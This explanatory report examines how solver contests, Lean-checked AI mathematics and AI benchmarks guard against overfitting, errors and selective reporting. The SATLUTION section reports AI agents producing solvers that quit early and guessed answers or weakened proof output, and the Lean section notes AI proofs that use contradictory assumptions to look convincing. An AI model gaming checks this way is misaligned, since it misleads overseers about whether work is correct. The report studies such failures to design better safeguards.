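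Both contests also require source code, so anyone can search it for stored answers or run the solver on new problems after the contest. But CASC receives the source separately from the program it runs, and relies on what Sutcliffe calls "the trusting assumption" that the two match. Reading the code also helps little if the tuning consists of thousands of learned numbers, so running the solver on new problems is a better test.

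Open code also leads to many of the near-copies that the other rules are meant to control. In 2026 the SAT Competition gave Armin Biere an award for open-source solvers. According to the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026), many winners were built on the code of these solvers.

### Do the rankings hold up on other problems?

If these rules work, a contest's winner should also do well on problems outside the contest. In *Competitions in AI*, Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues (2023) tested a weaker requirement, that small changes to the problem set should not change the ranking. They used results from the 2016 SAT Competition, in which 29 solvers ran on the main track's 500 problems.

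When each of the 500 problems was left out in turn, the ranking changed in 164 cases, and the order of the top three changed in 36. Fawcett and colleagues then bootstrapped the results, drawing 500 problems at random from the original 500, with repeats allowed, and ranking the solvers again. The official winner came first in only 38 per cent of 10,000 repetitions, and 16 different solvers came first at least once. Seventeen solvers were statistically tied for first place, including some that had officially finished sixteenth.

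The ranking in the contest's agile track was much more stable. The track had 5,000 problems, and only 30 of them could change the ranking if removed. Riss6 was the clear winner. A larger problem set therefore seems to help, though the tracks also differed in other ways.

These results measure luck in the choice of problems and do not show that anyone overfitted. But when 17 solvers are so close, a small amount of tuning can decide the prize. The real uncertainty may be even larger than Fawcett and colleagues found, because the bootstrap treats each problem separately, while contest problems come in families and a new contest might replace a whole family.

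*The QBF Gallery* (2015) reports a more reassuring result for solvers of quantified formulas. The organisers drew seven problem sets from a public library, taking six random problems from each family, and the solvers ranked the same on all seven. Giving each family equal weight stops a large family from deciding the result. However, any family with six problems or fewer would appear in full in every set, so the sets may have overlapped heavily. Developers also already knew the library, so the experiment could not show how the solvers would do on unfamiliar families.

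Old solvers provide a more direct test for overfitting. In a 2024 talk, Biere showed how many problems from the 2022 SAT Competition each year's winner could solve on the same computers:

| Year of the winning solver | Problems from 2022 solved |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 237 |
| 2017 | 237 |
| 2018 | 237 |
| 2019 | 245 |
| 2020 | 276 |
| 2021 | 284 |
| 2022 | 281 |
| 2023 | 272 |

Nobody could have tuned the solvers from 2016 to 2021 to problems that first appeared in 2022, so the rise from 237 to 284 is good evidence of real progress. The 2023 winner's developers could have studied the 2022 problems, yet their solver did worse on them than the three before it. If overfitting to the latest contest were severe, it should have done better. This is only one comparison, and it cannot rule out a slower drift in which the whole field adapts to the kinds of problems that contests favour.

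CASC makes a similar comparison in each contest by automatically entering the previous year's winners and an old version of Prover9. Readers can then see how much better the new provers do on the same problems.

The slower drift was the main worry at the October 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Fichte and colleagues report that a panel on benchmarks thought existing problem sets were often biased, because a small group of people supplies them or they come from areas where current tools already do well. Different mixtures of problems produce different rankings, and reusing the same problems encourages overfitting. The panel feared that contests could turn into narrow "examinations".

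The panel mostly proposed extending existing practices, such as using problems from entrants and changing the set from year to year. It also wanted researchers to receive proper credit for collecting good problems. Daniel Le Berre started an initiative to make such contributions easier. Its name, "my solver times out", suggests that it is meant for problems that current solvers cannot finish, which the SAT Competition's definition of "interesting" discourages. Kate Smith-Miles presented a method that places problems on a map according to their features. Empty regions show which kinds of problems are missing, and a program can then try to generate them.

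The seminar's participants preferred that organisers explain their selection and publish complete results, including the bad ones. They did not agree on one method that would make every contest fair.

### Solvers that AI writes

AI systems make overfitting easier because they can try far more versions of a solver than a person can. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, in which AI agents rewrite whole SAT solvers. The agents started with the code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned changes and another wrote the code. The new solver then ran on all 400 problems from the 2024 contest, which took about an hour on 800 computing nodes. Over 70 cycles, that comes to roughly 56,000 node-hours.

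Proof checking guarded against false answers to individual problems. Before a new version of the agents' solver could receive a performance score, a checker had to confirm its satisfying assignments and DRAT proofs on a set of test problems. In early trials without a starting set of rules, the checks caught solvers that stopped early and guessed "satisfiable", and others whose proof output the agents had accidentally weakened. In the full run, four versions failed the correctness tests, and 11 crashed on some problems.

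Yu and colleagues needed other safeguards against tuning. They banned optimisations for specific problems and combinations of several solvers. For the first 33 cycles, they also hid the PAR-2 score, the contest's ranking measure, to keep the agents from finding tricks that improved the score without improving the solver. The measure affected what the agents improved. While the agents aimed to solve as many problems as possible, they mostly improved on unsatisfiable ones. After they could see the PAR-2 score, they concentrated on solving satisfiable problems faster.

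A contest's scoring rule can influence people as well as AI agents. The 2025 human-written winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, had a similar profile, solving ten more satisfiable problems and four fewer unsatisfiable ones than the runner-up.

For the final test, Yu and colleagues used the 400 problems of the 2025 contest, which had played no part in the 70 cycles:

| Solver | How people built it | 2025 problems solved in the runs by Yu and colleagues | Official result |
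|---|---|---|---|
| Best three SATLUTION solvers | AI agents, starting from human-written code | 347, 345 and 344 | Did not compete |
| AE-Kissat-MAB | Human developers | 334 | 327 (first) |
| Kissat-public | Human developers | 331 | 321 (second) |

The human-written solvers did better here than in the official contest because the computers were different, so the right comparison is 347 with 334. All three AI-written solvers beat both human-written ones on problems from a later year. If the agents had only tuned their solvers to the 2024 problems, this lead would probably have disappeared.

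SATLUTION still faced an easier test than a real contest. The human teams had to submit their solvers before seeing the results, whereas Yu and colleagues ran theirs afterwards. If they chose the best three of dozens of versions by their 2025 results, some of the 13-problem lead would be due to luck. The 2025 set also included 100 problems from the Anniversary Track, which may have been available for longer. A separate score for the 184 newly submitted problems would be stronger evidence.

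### Separate prizes for AI

In 2026 the SAT Competition created awards for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which have their own subcategories in the Main, Experimental, Parallel and Cloud Tracks. These solvers follow the same rules as other entrants, including the Main Track's rule on proofs, but they cannot win the regular prizes.

*LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026), an enthusiastic article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced), reports that a team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the AI award for satisfiable problems in the Parallel Track. The team's software generated changes to a solver's code, tested them and discarded those that failed. According to 机器之心, an AI-tuned solver had to outperform the best non-AI solver to receive an award, but the competition's description of its tracks does not mention this condition.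 If this condition applied, the best solver for satisfiable problems in that track was ineligible for the regular prize.

Separate prizes make sense because a team with a large computing cluster can test thousands of changes, which few university groups can match. If AI-tuned versions of existing solvers took every prize, people who develop new ideas might stop entering, and later AI systems would have fewer ideas to build on. SATLUTION, for example, depended on five solvers published under the contest's source code rule. The Dagstuhl panel also preferred special tracks to excluding new methods, and expected the issue to arise soon because of generative AI.

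The separation is hard to enforce, however. The track description does not define "AI-generated" or "AI-tuned", and the organisers seem to rely on what entrants declare. Schreiber and colleagues, who developed the regular Parallel Track winner, stated that their code had not been AI-tuned and contained no lines "generated by autonomously acting AIs". This wording would still allow a programmer to accept suggestions from an AI assistant. Organisers can rarely tell from source code who wrote it, so a team that conceals its use of AI can compete for the regular prizes, which puts honest teams at a disadvantage.

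Automatic tuning is also much older than these awards. A program generates E's strategy schedules by analysing test results, and Drodi uses machine learning, yet both compete for CASC's ordinary trophies. CASC judges tuning by whether it generalises and whether the developer has explained it, which is closer to what a user of the prover needs to know.

Separate prizes are a fair way to reward human work, but a separate ranking would be misleading. Somebody choosing a solver for chip verification needs to know which one solves the most problems, whoever wrote it. Since the AI entrants in each track follow the same rules, the organisers could publish one table with every solver's score, mark the AI entries, and still give the regular prizes to people.

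## Which AI results already come with a proof a machine can check?

AI systems come closest to meeting the SAT Competition's rule when they do mathematics, because they can write proofs that the proof assistant Lean accepts or rejects. This eases what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck", which is that no researcher can personally check every result they rely on. In a SAT contest the organisers supply the formula, but in much of the AI mathematics published so far, the AI developer has supplied both the formal theorem and its proof, so readers also have to check that it is the right theorem.

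### What Lean checks

A Lean theorem has a name, a statement and a proof. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* starts with the simplest example:

`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

In Lean, the proof of 1 + 1 = 2 is `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", which means that both sides compute to the same value. Lean's kernel checks the proof by computing both sides, and it accepts the theorem because it gets 2 each time.

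Longer proofs use tactics, programs that search for a proof and write it out in full. Lecture notes from MIT explain that tactics and AI systems that write Lean don't have to be trustworthy, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Programs that add hints to SAT proofs don't have to be trustworthy either, because their output is also checked. De Moura notes in *Lean* (2026) that users can also export a proof and check it with an independent program, which guards against bugs in the kernel.

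People still have to check a proof's axioms, the statements it assumes without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three, but anyone can add more. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teaches students to tell a complete proof from a conditional one by running the command `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms a proof uses. For example, someone could add a widely believed conjecture as an axiom and derive a theorem from it. The kernel would accept the proof, but the theorem would lose its support if the conjecture turned out to be false. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) argued that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

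People also have to read the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but ℕ in Lean includes 0. A Lean version that lets a, b and c be any numbers in ℕ is therefore false, since setting all three to 0 and n to 3 gives a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it, so someone would soon notice the mistake.

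A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If the theorem accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no numbers would meet the condition, so the statement would be trivially true and a very short proof would pass. Rute lists contradictory assumptions among the ways an AI system can make a worthless proof look convincing, but adds that such tricks had been rare.

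Some formal statements are too long to check at a glance. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that are missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means, and Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

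Xena presents the proof itself as the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. If the definition of one group on the list were wrong, the real group would probably be missing, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. This argument doesn't cover a definition that is too loose, because including groups that don't belong on the list would only make the theorem easier to prove.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

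The largest collection of machine-checkable AI proofs so far appeared on 6 October 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the published results cover about 9 per cent of them.

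The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. According to a news summary in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. The mathematician Alex Townsend expected people to find more errors.

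About 45 per cent of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches errors, because all three withdrawals came from a single mistake. Even if Lean code made no difference, that mistake would have had about a 55 per cent chance of occurring in a paper without it.

A paper can also come with Lean code that does not check its main claim. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13 per cent) the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its main Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls impressive but is not the full conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

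In November, Xena wrote that for many of the papers nobody had yet systematically compared the statements or compiled the code, though Xena had no reason to expect failures. However, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the formal and informal versions differ "in subtle or significant ways".

Avigad and colleagues also describe a case in which a Lean proof was clearly useful. OpenAI had announced solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, that become infinite in finite time. Avigad and colleagues call the written proof mostly incomprehensible, but because of the Lean version there seems to be little doubt that the result is correct. Mathematicians were still angry about how OpenAI had obtained the result and whether it had properly credited other people's ideas, which no proof checker can settle.

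### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Another of OpenAI's results concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which every clause has three literals. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that, for some constant c > 0, every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the hypothesis is false.

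In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result. OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a formula with n variables and m clauses has a solution, and even counts the solutions, in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The factor log log n / √log n eventually shrinks towards zero, so the exponent falls below cn for any fixed c. But it shrinks very slowly. Here are its values with logarithms to base 2:

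| Number of variables n | log n | log log n / √log n |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 16 | 4/4 = 1 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 64 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 256 | 8/16 = 0.5 |

If the constant hidden in the O is 1, the algorithm is no faster on a formula with 65,536 variables than trying all 2ⁿ assignments, and a formula would need about 10⁷⁷ variables for the exponent to be halved. The result is important for theory, but the algorithm will not win a SAT competition.

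Other researchers accepted the result remarkably quickly:

- **26 October:** OpenAI released the paper with a Lean proof, and Anthropic later released a refutation of its own.
- **28 October:** Fortnow wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false, without having verified the proof personally. By then, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof.
- **28 November:** Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported an 18-page, self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. They had used ChatGPT extensively but described the main ideas as their own.

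A second refutation from Anthropic and theorists' success in rewriting the argument also contributed to this confidence. But the Lean proof probably let theorists start simplifying the argument immediately, when they might otherwise have spent weeks looking for a gap. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper. That is enough to refute the hypothesis, but anyone who needs the paper's bound has to rely on the written proof.

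Even with the formal check, OpenAI arranged for the experts Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study the proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding.

### First Proof and its referees

First Proof tests AI systems on research problems without requiring formal proofs. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not published, so a system cannot look up the solution. The project's two batches show how much work it takes to grade ordinary written proofs reliably.

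The first batch of ten problems appeared on 5 February 2026, and anyone could try them for a week. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that AI systems gave the organisers confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those already existed. OpenAI submitted ten solutions and believed six were probably right, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI's models had also worked with "expert feedback" from mathematicians, so nobody could tell how much the AI had done alone.

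For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, changed the procedure:

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | February 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Participants | Organisers |
| Human help during the test | Nobody could rule it out | Almost certainly none |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | Two or three expert referees per solution |
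| Result | 2 of 10 correct in the organisers' own tests | 7 of 10 solved by at least one of four systems |

The two results are not directly comparable because both the problems and the models had changed. Before the second test, the organisers tried its ten problems on several models with a 30-minute limit, and no model solved any of the problems.

In the test itself, each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without help. The organisers then gave the solutions random animal names and sent them to 30 referees, most of whom worked together at Harvard for two days. Referees chose one of four grades, from "essentially flawless" to "reject". The line between a pass and a fail ran between minor and major revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee was so sure that a specialist could fix it that there was no need to see the correction. Bad writing or missing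 citations could not push a correct, comprehensible solution below "minor revisions". The editors read the reports and settled on one grade:

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
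| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine grades because of a technical fault on one problem, and timeouts disrupted Momus. ProofCouncil and UCLA Moonshot are programs that call ChatGPT 5.5 Pro many times. Moonshot cost 41 times as much as using ChatGPT 5.5 Pro directly, and both got passing grades on the same five problems. ProofCouncil got passing grades on two problems that no other system solved. Its proof for one of them, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, was new and impressed the referees.

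The referees disagreed on a few solutions. One graded ProofCouncil's answer to problem 1 as flawless, while another wanted minor revisions. They debated whether its answer to problem 8 deserved major revisions or rejection, because the proof relied on a "fact" that was probably true but was not in the literature. On problem 10, one referee placed ChatGPT's answer between major revisions and rejection. None of these disagreements affected whether an answer passed or failed.

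This agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show how many errors every referee missed. The organisers did not test the referees by planting flawed proofs among the solutions, which is how the ProoVer contest tests proof checkers. Some of the errors the referees found were hard to see. For example, ChatGPT's proof for the heat equation problem quoted a known result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, which hid the main difficulty.

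### What each kind of check would catch

Lean would have blocked that step, because the quoted result would not have matched the one in the library. It would also have stopped ChatGPT's answer to problem 4, which cited a paper for a theorem that was essentially the problem itself and that the paper does not contain. In Lean, ChatGPT would have had to prove the theorem or add it as an axiom, and an added axiom would have shown up in the list of axioms. On problem 10, Momus invented its own definition of a key term. If the organisers had written the formal statement, Momus would have had to use their definition.

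The referees also caught problems that Lean cannot detect, such as uncited copying. On problem 2, ProofCouncil copied parts of an argument almost line by line, including the labels B, T, D and H, from a paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem.

Some of the problems had no fixed statement for Lean to check. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds, and the full answer is unknown. ProofCouncil settled some values of p and passed because the referees found its partial answer correct and new. Problem 9 was to find a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, meaning a description of what they count. Three systems gave different correct interpretations, and the referees judged how natural each was.

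Human grading took place from 4 to 8 June, and the organisers published everything on 10 June, nine days after the tests ended. If all 30 referees worked for both days at Harvard, they spent 60 working days between them on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half on each. That is fast for mathematics, but only because the organisers had recruited the referees in advance. At the same rate, refereeing OpenAI's 722 papers would take about 1,100 working days, and many of those papers are probably harder to read.

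Checking a finished Lean proof takes no expert time, but it can require a large computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, ran out of memory compiling it and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

### Could a contest require Lean proofs?

Lean's public formalisation leaderboard already accepts solutions only as Lean proofs. A program called Comparator checks each proof automatically, while people review the problems. According to the documentation on Lean's package site, Comparator takes a challenge file with the theorem and a solution file with the proof. It can restrict the proof to Lean's three usual axioms and can also check it with a second kernel.

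This division of work removes much of the difficulty with OpenAI's papers. The organisers write and check one formal statement per problem that every entrant has to prove. For First Proof, people would have had to check at most ten statements instead of 39 solutions. For a yes-or-no question, the organisers could publish the statement and its negation and let entrants choose which to prove.

Comparator does not check whether the challenge file is right. The Lean file for the paper on Lech's conjecture is in OpenAI's folder of Comparator challenges, so a successful check would confirm the corollary but would not show that the main theorem is missing from the file. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that, within a year, an AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and then turn out to be misstated or to exploit a bug. The flaw counts only if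 experienced Lean users take at least 48 hours to find it.

The time needed to write formal proofs used to be a decisive objection to them. *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026) gives a historical figure of 40 hours per textbook page. At that rate, an eight-page proof would take 320 hours, or eight working weeks. OpenAI's model formalised the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. Thakker concludes that formal proof has become about 10,000 times cheaper, but this compares a person's working time with a computer's running time and leaves out the price of the computing. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's estimate that solving ten earlier problems took about $2,000 worth of tokens, not including formalising the solutions.

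A more serious obstacle is that Mathlib covers some fields much better than others. It has more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors, according to slides from Lean (2026), but still lacks definitions that researchers use every day. The leaderboard therefore favours problems that need at most about a page of new definitions. It also favours problems with a published informal solution, so it tests how well a system can formalise a known argument more than whether it can find a new one. If First Proof adopted the limit on new definitions, it might have to drop problems such as the one on the heat equation, where ProofCouncil did its best work. Requiring proofs from SAT solvers long held back symmetry breaking in the same way.

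AI systems are filling some of these gaps. In an account reposted by skybrian, a mathematician recalls that formalising global class field theory, a central part of number theory, "seemed like a fantasy" in 2025. In June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used a model to formalise a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős, and the code seems to have included a proof of the missing theory. The mathematician called some of the code "horrible" and some of it decent.

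Such code may be of little use to anyone else. Avigad and colleagues describe a project to formalise a famous result on packing spheres in eight dimensions. After the company Math, Inc. produced an AI-generated version, the project's team threw that version away because they found that cleaning it up was more trouble than writing the proof again. Avigad and colleagues argue that a poor formalisation of known mathematics is worse than none, because it can discourage people from building a library that others can use. This matters less in a contest, where the proof only has to show that an answer is correct.

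Unreadable written proofs are a bigger problem, because referees cannot judge whether an idea is new if they cannot follow it. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a mathematician's complaint that most or all of OpenAI's papers were hard to read, even for experts. The mathematician also said that Claude produced a better-written version of one of them on request. If a result already has a Lean proof, readers can use such a rewrite to understand the argument and rely on the Lean proof for correctness.

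First Proof could therefore require Lean proofs for problems that can be stated with Mathlib, once its organisers have checked the formal statements. Referees would still check the other proofs for errors, but for the Lean proofs they could concentrate on originality and credit. The organisers should report results for the two groups separately, because a single score would favour systems strong in the fields Mathlib covers well.

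## Which competition rules work for AI capability tests without formal proofs?

Most AI scores rest on weaker evidence than a checked proof. A program may compare a model's final answer with a stored one, or run tests on the code the model wrote. If the model is an agent, meaning it carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, the program may check only the outcome, for example whether the agent booked the right flight. In other tests, people or other models judge the output. None of these methods shows that the system did the task as intended.

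A good score can therefore mislead in several ways, and different competition rules help against each:

| Question | How a good score can mislead | Rules that help |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system produce this output? | A person helped, or the agent found the answer online | Organisers run the systems and publish the records |
| Is the output correct? | The grader missed a mistake, or the model guessed | Wrong answers cost points, and audits can change the ranking |
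| Does the score predict performance on new tasks? | The model had seen the problems, or the developer published the luckiest of many attempts | Problems are hidden, new or supplied by many entrants, and each team has few entries |

### Who runs the test

Organisers of solver contests receive each program and run it on their own machines. AI developers rarely hand over their best models, so an outside tester has to send each task to the developer's servers and pay for the answers. The tester can still control the harness (the software that presents the task, supplies tools and sets time limits), but has to trust the developer about which model is answering. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, where nothing guarantees that the version on the leaderboard is the one customers can use.

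Outsiders can run many tests quite cheaply. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Their shared harness removed common programming mistakes, and hundreds of virtual machines running in parallel cut testing time from weeks to hours. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Hard problems cost far more. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each model $300 per problem on 68 open mathematics problems, so testing five models could have cost up to $102,000.

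The choice of harness can change a score greatly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar, game-like environments behave. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9 per cent. According to EconoTimes (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which organises the test, recorded that score with a "Provider Adapter" and 62.7 per cent with its own standard harness.

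A standard harness can hold a model back, so neither figure is simply the true one. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as animations and floor plans. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the index's first tests gave agents one hour for projects that took people 29 hours on average, and lacked much of the relevant software. One of its harnesses also had the agent pass video work to a separate model, Veo 3, so the agent's score partly measured Veo's weaknesses. The organisers later extended the time limit and installed more software.

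When a developer tests its rivals' models alongside its own, the conditions may also differ between models. In GDPval, OpenAI's own test of office work, OpenAI's models had web search and a tool for running code, while Claude models ran through Anthropic's website. Brand and Burnham found no details of how OpenAI had run the Gemini and Grok models. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave every model the same harness and found Claude Opus 4.6 well ahead of GPT-5.2. But Artificial Analysis used only the public tasks and an AI judge, so the harness may not explain the whole difference from OpenAI's results.

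Recording both scores, as the ARC Prize Foundation does, is a good solution because readers can compare models under equal conditions and see what a model can do with better support.

### Hidden problems

FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows both the value and the limits of keeping problems secret. Each problem has an answer, often a large number, that is hard to guess and easy for a program to check. The program checks only the answer, so a model gets full credit for a right answer even if its argument is faulty.

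OpenAI paid for most of the benchmark and has access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. As a safeguard, Epoch AI withholds some of the problems from OpenAI.

The higher a model's score, the less it can be explained by the developer having seen some of the problems in advance. Suppose a developer has seen 30 of 50 problems but not the other 20. If its model solves 12, all 12 could be problems the developer had seen, so readers need a separate score for the hidden ones. If the model solves 49, it must have solved at least 19 of the 20 hidden problems.

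By September 2026, scores on Tier 4, the hardest level, were in this upper range. henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved before. Astra scored 97.6 per cent, up from about 5 per cent for the best model at the July 2025 launch. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, so it can no longer distinguish between the best models. Keeping the problems secret cannot prevent saturation, because models can improve enough to solve problems they have never seen.

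Test questions are also harder to keep secret when the model is closed. Each test sends the questions to the developer's servers, and evaluators must then rely on the developer not to train on them. Singh and colleagues report that developers who serve their own models on Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt those models receive.

Keeping a test's problems secret makes the test harder to judge. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of an evaluator concealing some or all of its procedure. The organisers of the Remote Labor Index have published only 10 of its 240 projects, so Brand and Burnham had to judge its realism mostly from the description. All 480 tasks of APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law, are public, so anyone can examine them, but any developer can also train on them.

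### New problems and who writes them

Fresh problems reduce the need for secrecy. First Proof, the test on unpublished research problems, held three rounds in 2026 and used new problems each time.

Epoch AI used a new game to check how much a model's score depended on prior knowledge of the game. The strategy video game Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, and models' training data contains a lot about it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17 per cent of its runs at the hardest difficulty, and 35 per cent at the hardest difficulty of the sequel, which came out in 2026. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't show that Astra plays the sequel better. But if its skill had come only from training data about the original, it would probably have done much worse on the sequel.

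Problems can also become outdated without anyone leaking them. About 5 per cent of GDPval's tasks are set in a period that has since passed. One requires an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

Chatbot Arena receives new prompts every day, but developers can still tune their models to it. Singh and colleagues gave versions of a model the same amount of training but raised the share of Arena conversations in the data from zero to 70 per cent. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, while performance on other tasks improved little. The test prompts were new but familiar in style, much like a new map in a planning domain that developers already know.

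The SAT Competition gets new problems from its entrants and limits each team to 5 per cent of the set. AI testing has no close equivalent. OpenAI designed all of GDPval and also competes in it. OpenAI also chooses when to report results, and according to EconoTimes it gave none for GPT-6 Astra. It may have a harmless reason, since the best model had already matched or beaten human work on 74 per cent of tasks by February 2026.

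Five or six rival companies could each supply a share of the tasks, but this would be harder than in SAT competitions. A checker can test any answer to a SAT problem without relying on the team that submitted the problem. An AI task usually comes with an answer key or grading guide, and the supplier could write a guide that favours its own model. The companies would also reveal to each other which tasks they consider important. An independent organiser would have to review every task and keep each company's tasks secret from its rivals until the test was over.

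### One score from many attempts

On Chatbot Arena, a user writes a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 17 points should win about 52 per cent of the votes between them.

Singh and colleagues analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let some companies test many variants under false names and publish only the score they liked best. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and 16 on the image leaderboard. Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none.

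To measure how much private testing can help a developer, the researchers entered one model twice under different names. The identical copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Private testing lets a developer benefit from this variation by discarding the lower score.

A cap on the number of variants would reduce the inflation in the best score. If the margins are 95 per cent intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. By a rough calculation, the best of 27 identical variants would then score about 21 points too high on average, and the best of three about 9 points too high. Real variants differ, so their developer also learns which one Arena users prefer. Two versions of a larger model in the same experiment scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked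 between them.

Singh and colleagues recommend a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. Publishing every score matters more, since a developer limited to three variants could still hide two bad results. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and had far fewer private variants than Meta, so they have an interest in the reform. Even so, choosing the best score creates a bias regardless of who points it out.

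Caps on attempts work only if the organiser controls the test. A developer can privately run a public benchmark a hundred times and announce only the best result. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on a similar problem with AI solutions to open questions: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

One remedy for selective reporting is to fix everything about a test in advance. In one such test, an expert chose 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős, and five AI systems each tried all of them with the same budget and harness and no human help. The answers were Lean proofs, but the same plan would work with other kinds of grading. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four systems solved none. Announcing only the two successes would have given a very different impression.

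### What a wrong answer costs

Most AI benchmarks give zero points for a wrong answer and for no answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Contests such as SV-COMP and ProoVer deduct points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "don't know" scores 0. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c).

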